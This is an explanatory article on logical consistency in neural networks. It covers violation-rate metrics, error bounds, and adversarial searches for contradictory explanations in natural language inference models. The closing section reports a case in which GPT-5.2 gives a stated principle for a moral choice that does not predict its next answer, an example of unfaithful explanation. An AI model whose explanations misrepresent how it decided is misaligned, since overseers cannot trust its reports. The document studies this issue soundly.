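# Why neural networks that answer single questions well contradict themselves across questions

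## What it means for a model's answers to be consistent

A neural network can score well on a test that marks each question separately and still give answers that cannot all be true together. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) gives an example from a network built to answer questions about photographs. Given a picture with one bird in it, the network correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?", but then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?".

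A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one on labelled examples, engineers collect inputs for which people have supplied the right answer, such as a photograph with the question "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom". For each input, the network assigns a probability to every answer it can give. A training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many examples, the network tends to do well on new questions of the same sort. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the quantity that this training maximises as a sum with one term per example, so no term compares answers to different questions.

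A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of writing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training treats true and false sentences the same way. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample answers or with a score for each answer it produces.

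### Accuracy, consistency and two violation rates

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, with each answer marked separately. A model's answers to related questions are *consistent* if they can all be true together. To check this, a tester needs a *consistency rule*, a stated relation that the answers must satisfy.

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) write every such rule as L → R ("if L, then R"), where L and R are statements about the model's answers. In the bird example, L is "the answer to 'How many birds?' is 1" and R is "the answer to 'Is there 1 bird?' is yes". The rule fails only when L holds and R does not. Their own rules concern natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The simplest is that if sentence A contradicts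 sentence B, then B contradicts A.

Now let D be a collection of groups of related questions, and |D| the number of groups. The *global violation rate* is

ρ = (groups in which L holds and R fails) / |D|

and the *conditional violation rate* is

τ = (groups in which L holds and R fails) / (groups in which L holds).

When a test applies several rules at once, a group counts as a violation if it breaks any rule, and it counts in the denominator of τ if the "if" part of any rule applies. If *a* is the share of groups in which an "if" part applies, then τ = ρ/*a*, so τ is never smaller than ρ and can be much larger. Li and colleagues tested the A-and-B rule on 100,000 pairs of picture captions, and by their counts one network broke it on 16,091 of them, so ρ is about 16%. The "if" part applied only to the 26,803 pairs that the network labelled a contradiction in at least one of the two orders,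 so τ is 16,091/26,803, or about 60%.

Either rate can mislead by itself. A model can have a low ρ because it seldom gives the answer that triggers the rule. The conditional rate, τ, corrects for that but doesn't measure how often the rule is triggered. What a study conditions on also matters. *PotARCin* (2026), an evaluation built on abstract puzzles, compares a program in which the model defines a puzzle's rule with the model's other answers about the same puzzle. Its main analysis includes only cases in which the program is correct, on the grounds that disagreement with a wrong definition reveals little about whether the model uses the rule, so its denominator is narrower than the one in τ.

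Li and colleagues also show that the ordinary error rate is a special case of both ρ and τ. A labelled example is equivalent to a rule whose "if" part is always true, such as "whatever else is the case, the answer to this question is 'bathroom'". For a set of such rules, ρ and τ both equal the share of wrong answers.

### Truth, repetition and voting

Consistent answers need not be true. Suppose the network had answered the four bird questions with "2", "no", "yes" and "yes". Those answers are consistent, but three of them are wrong. The network's actual answers contradict one another and also include three wrong ones, so both sets would score 25% on a test that marks each question separately.

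Some ways of avoiding contradiction are useless. Every rule that Li and colleagues use applies only when the network has given at least one verdict of "entails" or "contradicts", so a network that always answers "neutral" breaks none of them. They report that training on the rules alone, with no labelled examples, can push a network to do this. Pres and colleagues raise the same worry about language models that become too cautious to give a definite answer.

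Consistency can even rise while correctness falls. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about seven British employment law cases that depended on whether a claim was filed in time. The model contradicted itself in four cases when asked the questions separately and in none when asked them together in one request, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a drop of one verdict may be chance.

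*Run-to-run variation* is a separate matter, in which the same model may give different answers to an identical question. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. This randomness can produce an apparent contradiction with no deeper cause, since a model that answers "yes" in six runs out of ten will sooner or later answer "yes" to one form of a question and "no" to another. To account for this, testers can set the temperature to zero, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did with ten models in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, or ask each question several times and check whether answers to different questions clash more often than repeated answers to one question do.

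"Self-consistency" is also the name of a method that makes use of randomness in a model's answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through the same problem many times and kept the most common final answer. With 40 samples per problem, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argue that the method works because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the most common answer can be right even if only 30% of the samples are, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another.

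Wang and colleagues named the method "self-consistency", and the name is still in use, but the vote only compares answers to the same question. If most runs give "1" for the number of birds and most runs give "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", voting returns the contradiction more dependably than a single run would. Other researchers use the word differently. Pres and colleagues use "self-consistency" for a relation between answers to different inputs, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for the rate at which a model's use of a concept in producing an output agrees with its use of that concept in checking the output. "Majority voting" is therefore the safer name for the 2022 method.

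### How much consistency accuracy buys

High accuracy does put a limit on contradiction, provided that the true answers obey the rule. Take a group of k questions. If the model answers all k correctly, its answers are the true ones, and the true ones obey the rule. Every violation therefore contains at least one error. The chance of at least one error among k answers cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

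ρ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ,

where εᵢ is the error rate on the i-th question of the group. With two questions at 10% error each, the model can break the rule in at most 20% of groups.

How far the rate falls below that ceiling depends on how often the model gets both questions in a pair wrong. Suppose two yes/no questions always have the same true answer, and the model gets each wrong 10% of the time. It contradicts itself exactly when it gets one right and the other wrong. If it never gets both wrong, this happens in 20% of pairs. If the errors are independent, it happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. If the errors always occur together, the model never contradicts itself, even though it gets both questions wrong in 10% of pairs.

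A network may contradict itself more often than the 20% ceiling suggests, for two reasons. The first is that the ε's are error rates on the specific questions in the group, whereas a published accuracy figure comes from whatever questions the test contained. In the collection of picture questions behind the bird example, Ribeiro and colleagues found numbers in 12.3% of the answers but only 0.3% of the questions. A network trained on that collection often has to produce "1" as an answer but rarely sees "1" in a question. If it got half of the questions containing numbers wrong, those mistakes would add at most 0.15 percentage points to its overall error rate on a test with the same mix, which is too little to notice. But the ceiling for the bird pair would rise from 20% to 60%.

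The other way around the bound is to change the denominator, because the bound covers the global rate ρ but not the conditional rate τ. If the "if" part applies in a quarter of the groups, a global rate of 20% is a conditional rate of 80%. If it applies in only a fifth of them, the conditional rate is 100%, and a model that is right nine times in ten breaks the rule every time the rule applies. The network tested on captions is a milder case. It scored about 90% on a standard inference test, and its global rate of 16% is below the 20% ceiling that two error rates of 10% would give. That ceiling need not hold here, because the captions had no labels and the network's accuracy on them is unknown. A reader of the accuracy score would not have guessed that the network's conditional rate was 60%.

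The bound is uninformative for large sets of questions. With twenty questions at 5% error each, it reaches 100%. A more informative figure requires the further assumption that errors are independent, so that accuracies multiply. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives an example with two questions, where accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 make a joint accuracy of 0.56. Twenty answers at 95% accuracy are all correct with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and those sets must be consistent. The other 64% contain at least one error, which may or may not cause a contradiction.

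Besides independence, the multiplication assumes that the model is as likely to solve each problem in a set as alone, a condition that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) spells out. Without independence, a model with 95% accuracy on sets of twenty questions could get anywhere from none of the sets fully correct, if each contains exactly one error, to 95% of them, if all the errors fall in the other 5%.

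In some tests, multiplying per-question success rates predicts success over a series of questions surprisingly well. Huang and colleagues had models assess medical trials using a checklist in which some questions apply only after certain earlier answers. They scored whether a model marked a question "not applicable" exactly when its own earlier answers called for that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 98.88% of questions, which predicts a rate of 89.35% for ten in a row; the observed rate was 88.99%. For the open model Qwen3 32B, 80.83% per question predicts 11.90% over ten, and the observed rate was 8.80%. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a guessing game in which one wrong step can lose the whole game. Five leading models together won 95% of two-round games and 55% of ten-round games, roughly what a success rate of 93% per round would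 produce. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot show whether an early mistake makes later ones more or less likely.

*seqBench* (2025) provides evidence against a fixed, independent chance of error per step. In its planning problems, a mistake at an early step, such as the fifth, was much more likely when the whole problem ran to 80 steps than when it ran to 20. The 36% figure is therefore best taken as an illustration of how fast small error rates add up, and a model may do better or much worse on any particular set of twenty questions.

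### What a contradiction proves

Contradictions let a tester estimate a minimum number of errors without an answer key. If every violation contains an error, there are at least as many errors as violations. The 16,091 violations among the caption pairs therefore imply at least 16,091 wrong verdicts out of 200,000, an error rate of at least 8%, on sentences that no person had labelled. If the rule has exceptions, some of the violations may contain no error, so the count could overstate the minimum.

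The tester cannot learn from a contradiction alone which answer is wrong. Of the four answers about birds, two would be wrong if the picture contained no birds, three if it contained one, and two if it contained two. Anyone can therefore conclude, without seeing the picture, that at least two answers are wrong. But the picture shows one bird, so someone who chose the count that makes the most answers correct would wrongly choose zero or two.

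Zhyrko and colleagues also compared each verdict in the employment cases with the calculation the model had written beside it. The two disagreed in six of 21 responses from three GPT models. Each disagreement showed that the model had made a mistake, but not whether the mistake was in the dates or the verdict. The tribunal rulings showed that the verdict was wrong in all six responses, because the model had called a late claim timely.

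## The 2019 study of contradictory explanations by Camburu and colleagues

Zhyrko and colleagues compared each employment verdict with the calculation beside it, but a tester can also compare a model's explanations with one another. For *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues wrote a program that searches for contradictions between explanations. They ran it on a neural network that explained its answers in English, and it found hundreds of pairs such as "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside". They published the study in July 2020, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

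A network's explanations can contradict each other even when its answers do not. Camburu and colleagues imagine a network that answers two questions about the same photograph. It answers "yes" to "Is there an animal in the image?" and explains that there is a dog. It then answers "no" to "Can you see a Husky in the image?" and explains that there is no dog. Both answers could be right, since the animal might be a poodle or a cat, but the explanations cannot both be true.

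### Sentence pairs and human explanations

The tested network did natural language inference, which means labeling how one sentence, the *premise*, relates to a second, the *hypothesis*. The label is *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if it rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if it does neither.

The sentences came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid workers the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a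 stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise and each new one a hypothesis, which produced 570,152 pairs. Four more people then labelled each of the 10,000 pairs in the test set. Leaving out the pairs on which no three of the five people (the writer and the four labellers) agreed reduces the test set to 9,824.

"Contradiction" would mean little unless both captions described the same picture. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. The same is true of some explanations. "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" contradict each other only if they refer to the same image, whereas "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" do so regardless of the image.

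*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to the whole SNLI corpus. Workers saw a pair together with its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a sentence explaining the label. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", one worker wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". The instructions asked for explanations that make sense by themselves, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". Many of the explanations are therefore general claims that a tester can compare across different pairs. The team graded a random 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and almost 20% for entailment.

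One reason for collecting explanations was that a network can get SNLI labels right by using shortcuts. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in a hypothesis usually go with the label "contradiction". Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only hypotheses, and it got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. When they trained a similar network to write explanations from hypotheses alone, it scored only 6.83 out of 100, counting partial marks. A network that writes correct explanations is therefore much less likely to be relying on such shortcuts.

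### The network under test

The 2019 study tested a two-part network from the e-SNLI work for contradictory explanations. The first part takes a premise and a hypothesis and generates an explanation. The second part predicts a label from that explanation alone.

The model that writes the explanations uses three LSTM ("long short-term memory") networks. An LSTM processes a sentence word by word, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the words so far. One LSTM processes the premise and another the hypothesis, each in both directions, and the third produces the explanation one word at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the words of the premise and the hypothesis that set how much each one influences the next word of the explanation.

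The training penalty is the usual negative logarithm, added up over the words of the human explanation for a pair:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, premise, hypothesis),

where wₜ is the t-th of those words. Here too, no term compares the explanations for different hypotheses.

The team trained the label reader separately, and it reached 96.83% accuracy on the test set from explanations alone, because the workers tended to phrase their explanations differently for each label. They often wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. Some explanations are ambiguous without the sentences they explain. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

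Together, the two parts labelled 81.71% of test pairs correctly. A design that chose the label first and then explained it scored 83.96%, but its explanations were much worse. Among the first 100 test pairs, it correctly explained 34.68% of the labels it got right, compared with 64.27% for the two-part network. The team concluded that the two-part network was slightly less accurate but made it easier to trust that its correct labels were based on the right reasons.

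### How the search works

Let x be the premise, h the hypothesis and e(x, h) the explanation that the network writes for them. The program keeps x fixed and looks for a new hypothesis h′ such that e(x, h′) contradicts e(x, h). It only has to submit sentence pairs and read the replies, so it needs no access to the network's parameters.

Before the search begins, the researchers train a second network, the reverse model, to produce a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. It has the same design as the network that writes the explanations, and on the test set it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word in 32.78% of cases. That is good enough because many hypotheses can lead to the same explanation, and the search needs only one of them.

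For each explanation the tested network gave, the program then builds a list of sentences that contradict it. It deletes any "not" or "n't" in the explanation, one occurrence at a time. It never inserts a "not", since that could make the sentence ungrammatical. It also uses templates that the researchers wrote by hand from common phrasings in e-SNLI, sorted by label. If an explanation fits a template for one label, the program moves its key words into the templates for the other two. For example, "Dog is a type of animal" fits the entailment template "X is a type of Y", so the program puts "dog" and "animal" into the neutral and contradiction templates, with results such as "not every dog is animal", "dog is not animal" and "dog is the opposite of animal".

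Next, the program gives the reverse model each sentence on the list, together with the original premise, and the model generates a new hypothesis. The program then gives the premise and the new hypothesis to the tested network, which generates an explanation. If this explanation matches any sentence on the list character for character, the program records a contradiction.

This last step is hard because the network must produce a whole sentence exactly. Earlier attacks on text-generating networks had easier goals. Camburu and colleagues cite one that tried to force chosen words into automatic summaries. It succeeded 99% of the time with one required word and only 37% of the time with three.

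The snowboarding contradiction came about as follows. The premise was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair".

| | Test set | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A guy is outside in the snow. | The guy is outside. |
| Label given | entailment | contradiction |
| Explanation given | Snowboarding is done outside. | Snowboarding is not done outside. |

The test-set explanation "snowboarding is done outside" contains no "not" to delete, but it fits the entailment template "X is Y". The contradiction template "X is not Y" turns it into "snowboarding is not done outside". The reverse model generated the hypothesis "The guy is outside" for this sentence, and the tested network, given that hypothesis, wrote the same sentence as its explanation.

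The labels are inconsistent here too. Anyone who is outside in the snow is outside, so a premise that entails the longer hypothesis must also entail the shorter one, but the network labelled the shorter one a contradiction. The new input, "The guy is outside", is a very plain caption, so unusual wording can't explain the mistake.

### What the search found

The program started from the 9,824 test pairs and discarded 2.6% of them because the network's explanation contained no negation and fitted no template. From the rest it found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Different new hypotheses often led to the same two explanations, so 540 of these pairs of explanations are distinct, with an average of about 1.9 hypotheses each.

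Camburu and colleagues checked whether the machine-generated hypotheses were realistic, since a contradiction is less worrying if only nonsense can trigger it. They read 100 of the distinct pairs and judged the new hypothesis realistic for its premise in 82% of them. Most of the unrealistic hypotheses repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training". Applying the 82% to all 540 pairs gives about 443, and 443/9,824 is the 4.51% that they report as the success rate of their search. Because the estimate rests on a sample of 100, the true number of realistic pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 480.

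They also looked for contradictions by hand, in three ways, and found none. First, they read the network's explanations for the first 50 test pairs. These dealt with different subjects, so no two were likely to conflict.

They then collected explanations on subjects where the program had already found contradictions. Camburu (2020) clarifies in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, that the network had generated these explanations for test pairs. The word "woman" appeared in 1,150 of them, and she read a random 20. "Snowboarding" appeared in 16, and she read them all. "Prisoner" appeared in only one, so there was nothing to compare it with. The program had still found a contradiction about prisoners because it could write a new hypothesis. For a man talking to two guards, the network had said "The man is not necessarily a prisoner". When the program wrote the hypothesis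 "A prisoner talks to two guards", the network said "A man is a prisoner".

In their last attempt, Camburu and colleagues used a method from Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), who in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* swapped a word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis, such as "footbridge" and "bridge". The swap made the networks they tested less accurate. One network labelled 89.8% of such pairs correctly before the swap and 64.8% after it, and only 31.5% of the pairs in which the swap changed the correct label. The explaining network did well on the few examples that Camburu and colleagues tried. With "bird" in the premise and "swan" in the hypothesis, it wrote "Not all birds are a swan", and with the words swapped, it wrote "A swan is a bird".

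Camburu and colleagues take the failed manual searches as a sign that the network does not contradict itself frequently. The searches were so small that they are weak evidence even for this limited claim. If 5% of the explanations about women contradicted what the network usually says about women, a random sample of 20 would still include no contradictions about 36% of the time.

### How much the 4.51% supports

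The 4.51% figure is the number of contradictory pairs divided by the number of test pairs. One test pair can lead to several contradictions, so the share of test pairs affected may be lower than 4.51%. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), who built a faster search in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, count each affected test pair only once.

The 4.51% figure is also not a global violation rate, which requires question groups chosen without regard to how the model will answer. The program built each new hypothesis to provoke a contradiction, tried many of them and counted the successes. The share of attempts that succeeded is probably much lower than 4.51%. The dog example produces at least 15 candidate sentences. If every explanation that the program kept had produced 15, the 1,044 successes would have come from about 144,000 attempts, a rate of 0.7%. The study gives no figure for how often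 a person typing in ordinary hypotheses would run into a contradiction.

The search shows that contradictions exist and that a simple program can find them. It must also have missed some, because it accepts only exact matches. If the network had written "Snowboarding is an indoor sport", the program would have missed it. Some sentences on the lists, such as "not all dog are animal", will seldom match anything because a network trained on mostly grammatical English is unlikely to write them. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), the wording of e-SNLI explanations varies so much that researchers who use them to assess a system draw 50 to 100 and compare them by hand. Camburu and colleagues suggest replacing the exact match with a network trained to recognise contradictory explanations, but leave this for later work.

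The templates can also wrongly count a pair of explanations as contradictory. They are swapped because two labels exclude each other, so an explanation in the form of one label should contradict an explanation in the form of another. But labels exclude each other only for the same premise and hypothesis, and the search changes the hypothesis. For example, "Not every patient is a man" is a neutral explanation. Moving its key words into a contradiction template gives "patient is not the same as a man", and both sentences are true.

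Some of the contradictions in the study are doubtful for a similar reason. For a premise about a hockey player in a helmet, the network wrote "A hockey player in helmet is playing hockey" in one case and "A hockey player in helmet doesn't imply playing hockey" in the other. These sentences conflict as reasons, because the first treats the premise as enough to conclude that someone is playing and the second denies that it is. Taken literally, though, both could be true, since the player in the picture may well be playing even though hockey players in helmets sometimes stand around. "Biker and man are different" and "A biker is a man" are also hard to judge, because "different" could mean only that the two words have different meanings.

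In the hand check, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic. The estimate of 443 adjusts for that figure but not for doubtful contradictions, and the check does not show how common those are. Other pairs clearly contradict each other, such as "A family is a group of people" and "A family is not a group of people", and a few of these are enough to show that the network contradicts itself.

A more serious limit is that the network's explanations were not very accurate. More than a third of them failed the 2018 hand check even when the label was right, and explanations for wrong labels were unlikely to be correct. The ceiling given earlier allows a model with error rates like these to contradict itself in most pairs of questions. The study is therefore good evidence that a network can score about 82% on labels while giving contradictory reasons, but not that a network with accurate explanations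 would do the same.

### An unfaithful explanation or a faulty decision

Camburu and colleagues conclude that a pair of contradictory explanations reveals at least one of two faults. An explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning that it does not describe what actually produced the answer. If both explanations are faithful, the network decided on a faulty basis in at least one case.

Suppose the imagined photograph does contain a dog. The network may detect the dog when asked about animals but miss it when asked about Huskies. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the second decision. Alternatively, the network may detect the dog both times and answer "no" to the second question because the dog is not a Husky. That decision would be sound, and the fault would lie in the explanation that there was no dog.

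The search cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from a faulty decision, because it records only the network's inputs and outputs, and both problems can produce exactly the same words. The 2019 study doesn't attempt to separate them. Camburu, who by then calls the method InconsistVerif, lists the question as open in her thesis.

The tested network predicts the label from the explanation alone. When it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and labelled "The guy is outside" a contradiction, it based the label on that false sentence. For this network, a false explanation is therefore normally also a faulty decision. A network that chooses the label before generating the explanation could produce a sound label and an invented explanation.

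Predicting the label from the explanation does not make the explanation fully faithful. The explanation determines the label, but it may not describe how the model that generated it arrived at it. The model that predicts the label may also respond more to a sentence's form than to its content. Since e-SNLI explanations follow different templates for different labels, "is not" may be enough to signal a contradiction whatever the sentence is about. The explanation model could then in effect select a label first and convey it through the template, filling the gaps with words about snowboarding. Camburu and colleagues claim only that putting the explanation first makes faithful explanations more likely.

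Camburu and colleagues note that, because of the same design, forcing a new explanation on this network also forces a new label with high probability. The two labels differ in all eight contradictions they print. Two hypotheses can deserve different labels, but several of the new labels are plainly wrong. For instance, the network labelled "A family walking with a soldier" a contradiction of "A group of people walking down a street". This network's contradictory explanations therefore often reflect a labelling error, and the study cannot show how often explanations contradict each other when every label is right, as in the example of the dog and the Husky.

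To test whether the label reader uses the content of an explanation, a researcher could change "Snowboarding is not done outside" to "Snowboarding is not done indoors" and give the label reader both sentences. If the premise is about a man snowboarding, the second sentence supports the hypothesis that he is outside. If the label stayed at "contradiction", that would suggest that the label reader was responding to "is not". A single pair would prove little, because the label reader never sees the hypothesis and many such sentences are ambiguous without it, but a large set of pairs would show how much the label depends on the meaning of the explanations.

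## Later tests of explanations, up to large language models

Camburu and colleagues had to write their templates by hand, and the network they tested often gave wrong explanations. Researchers have since built a faster search and run it on networks that give better explanations, and these networks contradicted themselves too. With large language models, researchers mostly test instead whether the model goes on to behave as its explanation suggests it will.

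### Opposites from a knowledge base

Jang and colleagues replaced the handmade templates with ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. ConceptNet stores each fact as two terms and a relation, such as "dirt bike, is a, motorcycle", and some of its relations mark opposites. The program has three ways to turn an explanation into a sentence that should contradict it:

- It deletes a "not", as the old program did, or adds one to a sentence of the form "A is B" or "A has B", where the result stays grammatical.
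- It replaces one adjective or adverb with its antonym.
- It replaces the last noun with an unrelated one, so that "human" might become "plant".

The rest of the method is the same as in 2019, from the reverse model to the exact match. Given a premise about a man on a dirt bike and the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", one network generated the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike". Given the same premise and the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike", it generated "A dirt bike is not a motorbike".

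Jang and colleagues report each search's *success rate*, the share of test examples for which it finds at least one contradiction, and its *hit rate*, the number of contradictions divided by the number of candidate sentences. They ran both searches on WT5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters that writes an answer and an explanation. On e-SNLI, the old search took 10 days to try 24 million candidates and succeeded on 2.19% of test pairs. The new one took 40 minutes to try 88,000 candidates and succeeded on 12.88%, with a hit rate about a thousand times higher.

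A search's success rate depends on both the search and the network. WT5-base was the same network both times, so the rise from 2.19% to 12.88% reflects a better search. If the contradictions are genuine, the success rate is a minimum for the share of examples on which a contradiction exists, and a better search might raise it again. The old search's 24 million candidates come to more than 2,400 per test pair. If it tried a similar number per pair on the 2019 network, the share of attempts that succeeded there was far below the 0.7% estimated earlier.

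The new search also found contradictions in two other networks, NILE and CAGE. CAGE answers multiple-choice questions from Cos-E, a collection of common-sense questions with human explanations. The search program changes only the two wrong options in each of these questions.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Quality of explanations (0 to 1) | Success rate | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
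| NILE, e-SNLI | 90.7% | 0.80 | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 90.6% | 0.76 | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 61.4% | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base, Cos-E | 65.1% | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.84% |

For the quality score, three paid workers judged whether each of 200 explanations justified the network's answer. On e-SNLI, their verdict was "yes" or "weak yes" for 80% of WT5-base's explanations and 83% of NILE's. These results show that a network can contradict itself even when most of its explanations are good, which the 2019 study could not show.

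These figures are less useful for ranking the networks. NILE's success rate is a quarter of WT5-base's, but its hit rate is higher, at 2.27% against 1.70%. The search must therefore have had far fewer candidates to try on NILE, probably about 16,000, perhaps because its explanations are worded in ways that the three rules seldom fit.

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. On Cos-E, the workers preferred WT5-base's explanations to CAGE's, yet the search found contradictions in more than twice as many of WT5-base's examples. This can happen because the workers graded each explanation separately, as an accuracy test does with answers. A vague explanation may also get a low grade but give the search little to contradict.

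However, the evidence for this conclusion is thin. The Cos-E rates are all consistent with a test set of about 950 questions, so the comparison would be between nine questions and four. One of the contradictions that Jang and colleagues print for CAGE is also doubtful, since "a stove heats the room" and "a stove heats the outside" could both be true. The order is reversed on e-SNLI, where NILE has both the better explanations and the lower success rate.

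### Repair by adding facts

Many of the contradictory explanations were false statements about the world, so Jang and colleagues tried giving the networks relevant facts. For each thing mentioned in the fixed part of the input, their program looks up every ConceptNet fact about it and gives each fact the score

s = w × N / Nᵣ,

where w is the weight that ConceptNet attaches to the fact, N is the number of facts found and Nᵣ is the number that share its relation. A fact with an unusual relation therefore scores higher. The program adds the best fact for each thing to the input as a sentence. In the dirt bike example, one of the added facts was that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, and WT5-base then explained both hypotheses with "A dirt bike is a motorbike".

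The added facts lowered all four success rates (last column of the table) without lowering accuracy or the quality scores. Jang and colleagues report that, after this repair, their search no longer found a contradiction in 58% of the examples where it had previously found one, and that about 20% of the remaining contradictions were new.

These two percentages cannot both describe WT5-base on e-SNLI. If 58% of its affected pairs had dropped out and a fifth of the pairs affected afterwards were new, its success rate would have fallen to about 6.8%, but it fell only to 11.45%. The percentages are probably averages over networks that benefited by very different amounts.

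The repair can work only if the added fact is relevant. For a premise about a family with waves lapping at their feet, the program added that feet have fingerprints. The network still wrote for one hypothesis that the waves implied the family was at the beach, and for another that they implied the family was not.

### Follow-up questions from an explanation

Searching for exact matches suits networks that write short, formulaic sentences. Large language models write longer and more varied explanations, so a tester has to compare meanings. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that turns a model's explanation into yes/no questions and works out which answers would be consistent with that explanation.

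The program breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. It then looks for statements about one of the answer options, preferably a fact in the question that connects to a claim in the explanation. A language model turns these into a follow-up question, and the program compares the tested model's reply with the expected one.

In one example, two guests share a table at a charity dinner. The Jewish guest is donating items for auction, the Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The explanation from Google's Flan-UL2 was that the Jewish guest was giving because they were donating items, but its answer was then the Sikh guest. One follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving items, and the expected reply is "yes".

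Villa and colleagues measured the quality of the follow-up questions but do not report how often Flan-UL2 contradicted itself. For 20 of its explanations, three annotators graded each follow-up. To earn full marks, a follow-up had to be a clear yes/no question that could expose a contradiction and come with the correct expected reply. The best version of the program, which used Meta's Llama 3 to extract statements and write questions, earned full marks for 45.0% of its follow-ups. Llama 3 alone, with a plain instruction to write follow-up questions, earned them for 38.3%.

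That is 18 of 40 against 23 of 60, too small a difference to mean much. The program did better at avoiding bad questions. It failed to produce a question or an expected reply in 30.0% of cases, but these failures are easy to detect and discard. Without such failures, the program scored 18 of 28, and Llama 3 alone scored 23 of 56.

The expected replies are a weak point. For the charity dinner, the program also generated the question "Is donating items giving?" with the expected reply "no". A model that replied "no" to this question and "yes" to the other one about donating would match both expected replies but contradict itself. The program also does not check whether an explanation supports the model's own answer, and Flan-UL2's explanation in the dinner example did not.

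### Predicting a model's next answer

Several studies from 2026 measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. The observer can be a person or a language model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. An observer who trusted the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue straight again, but it chose to swerve. An explanation such as "with equal numbers, I spare the women" would have led the observer to the right prediction.

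An observer can often guess the second answer without any explanation, simply by assuming that it will match the first. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each observer predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the two accuracies, their *normalized simulatability gain* is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10/30, or about 33%. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead the observer on balance.

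The study tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Most of the 7,000 pairs of questions came from tables of real data, such as medical records. For example, a model might have to say whether each of two patients has heart disease, when the patients differ in at most two respects. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%.

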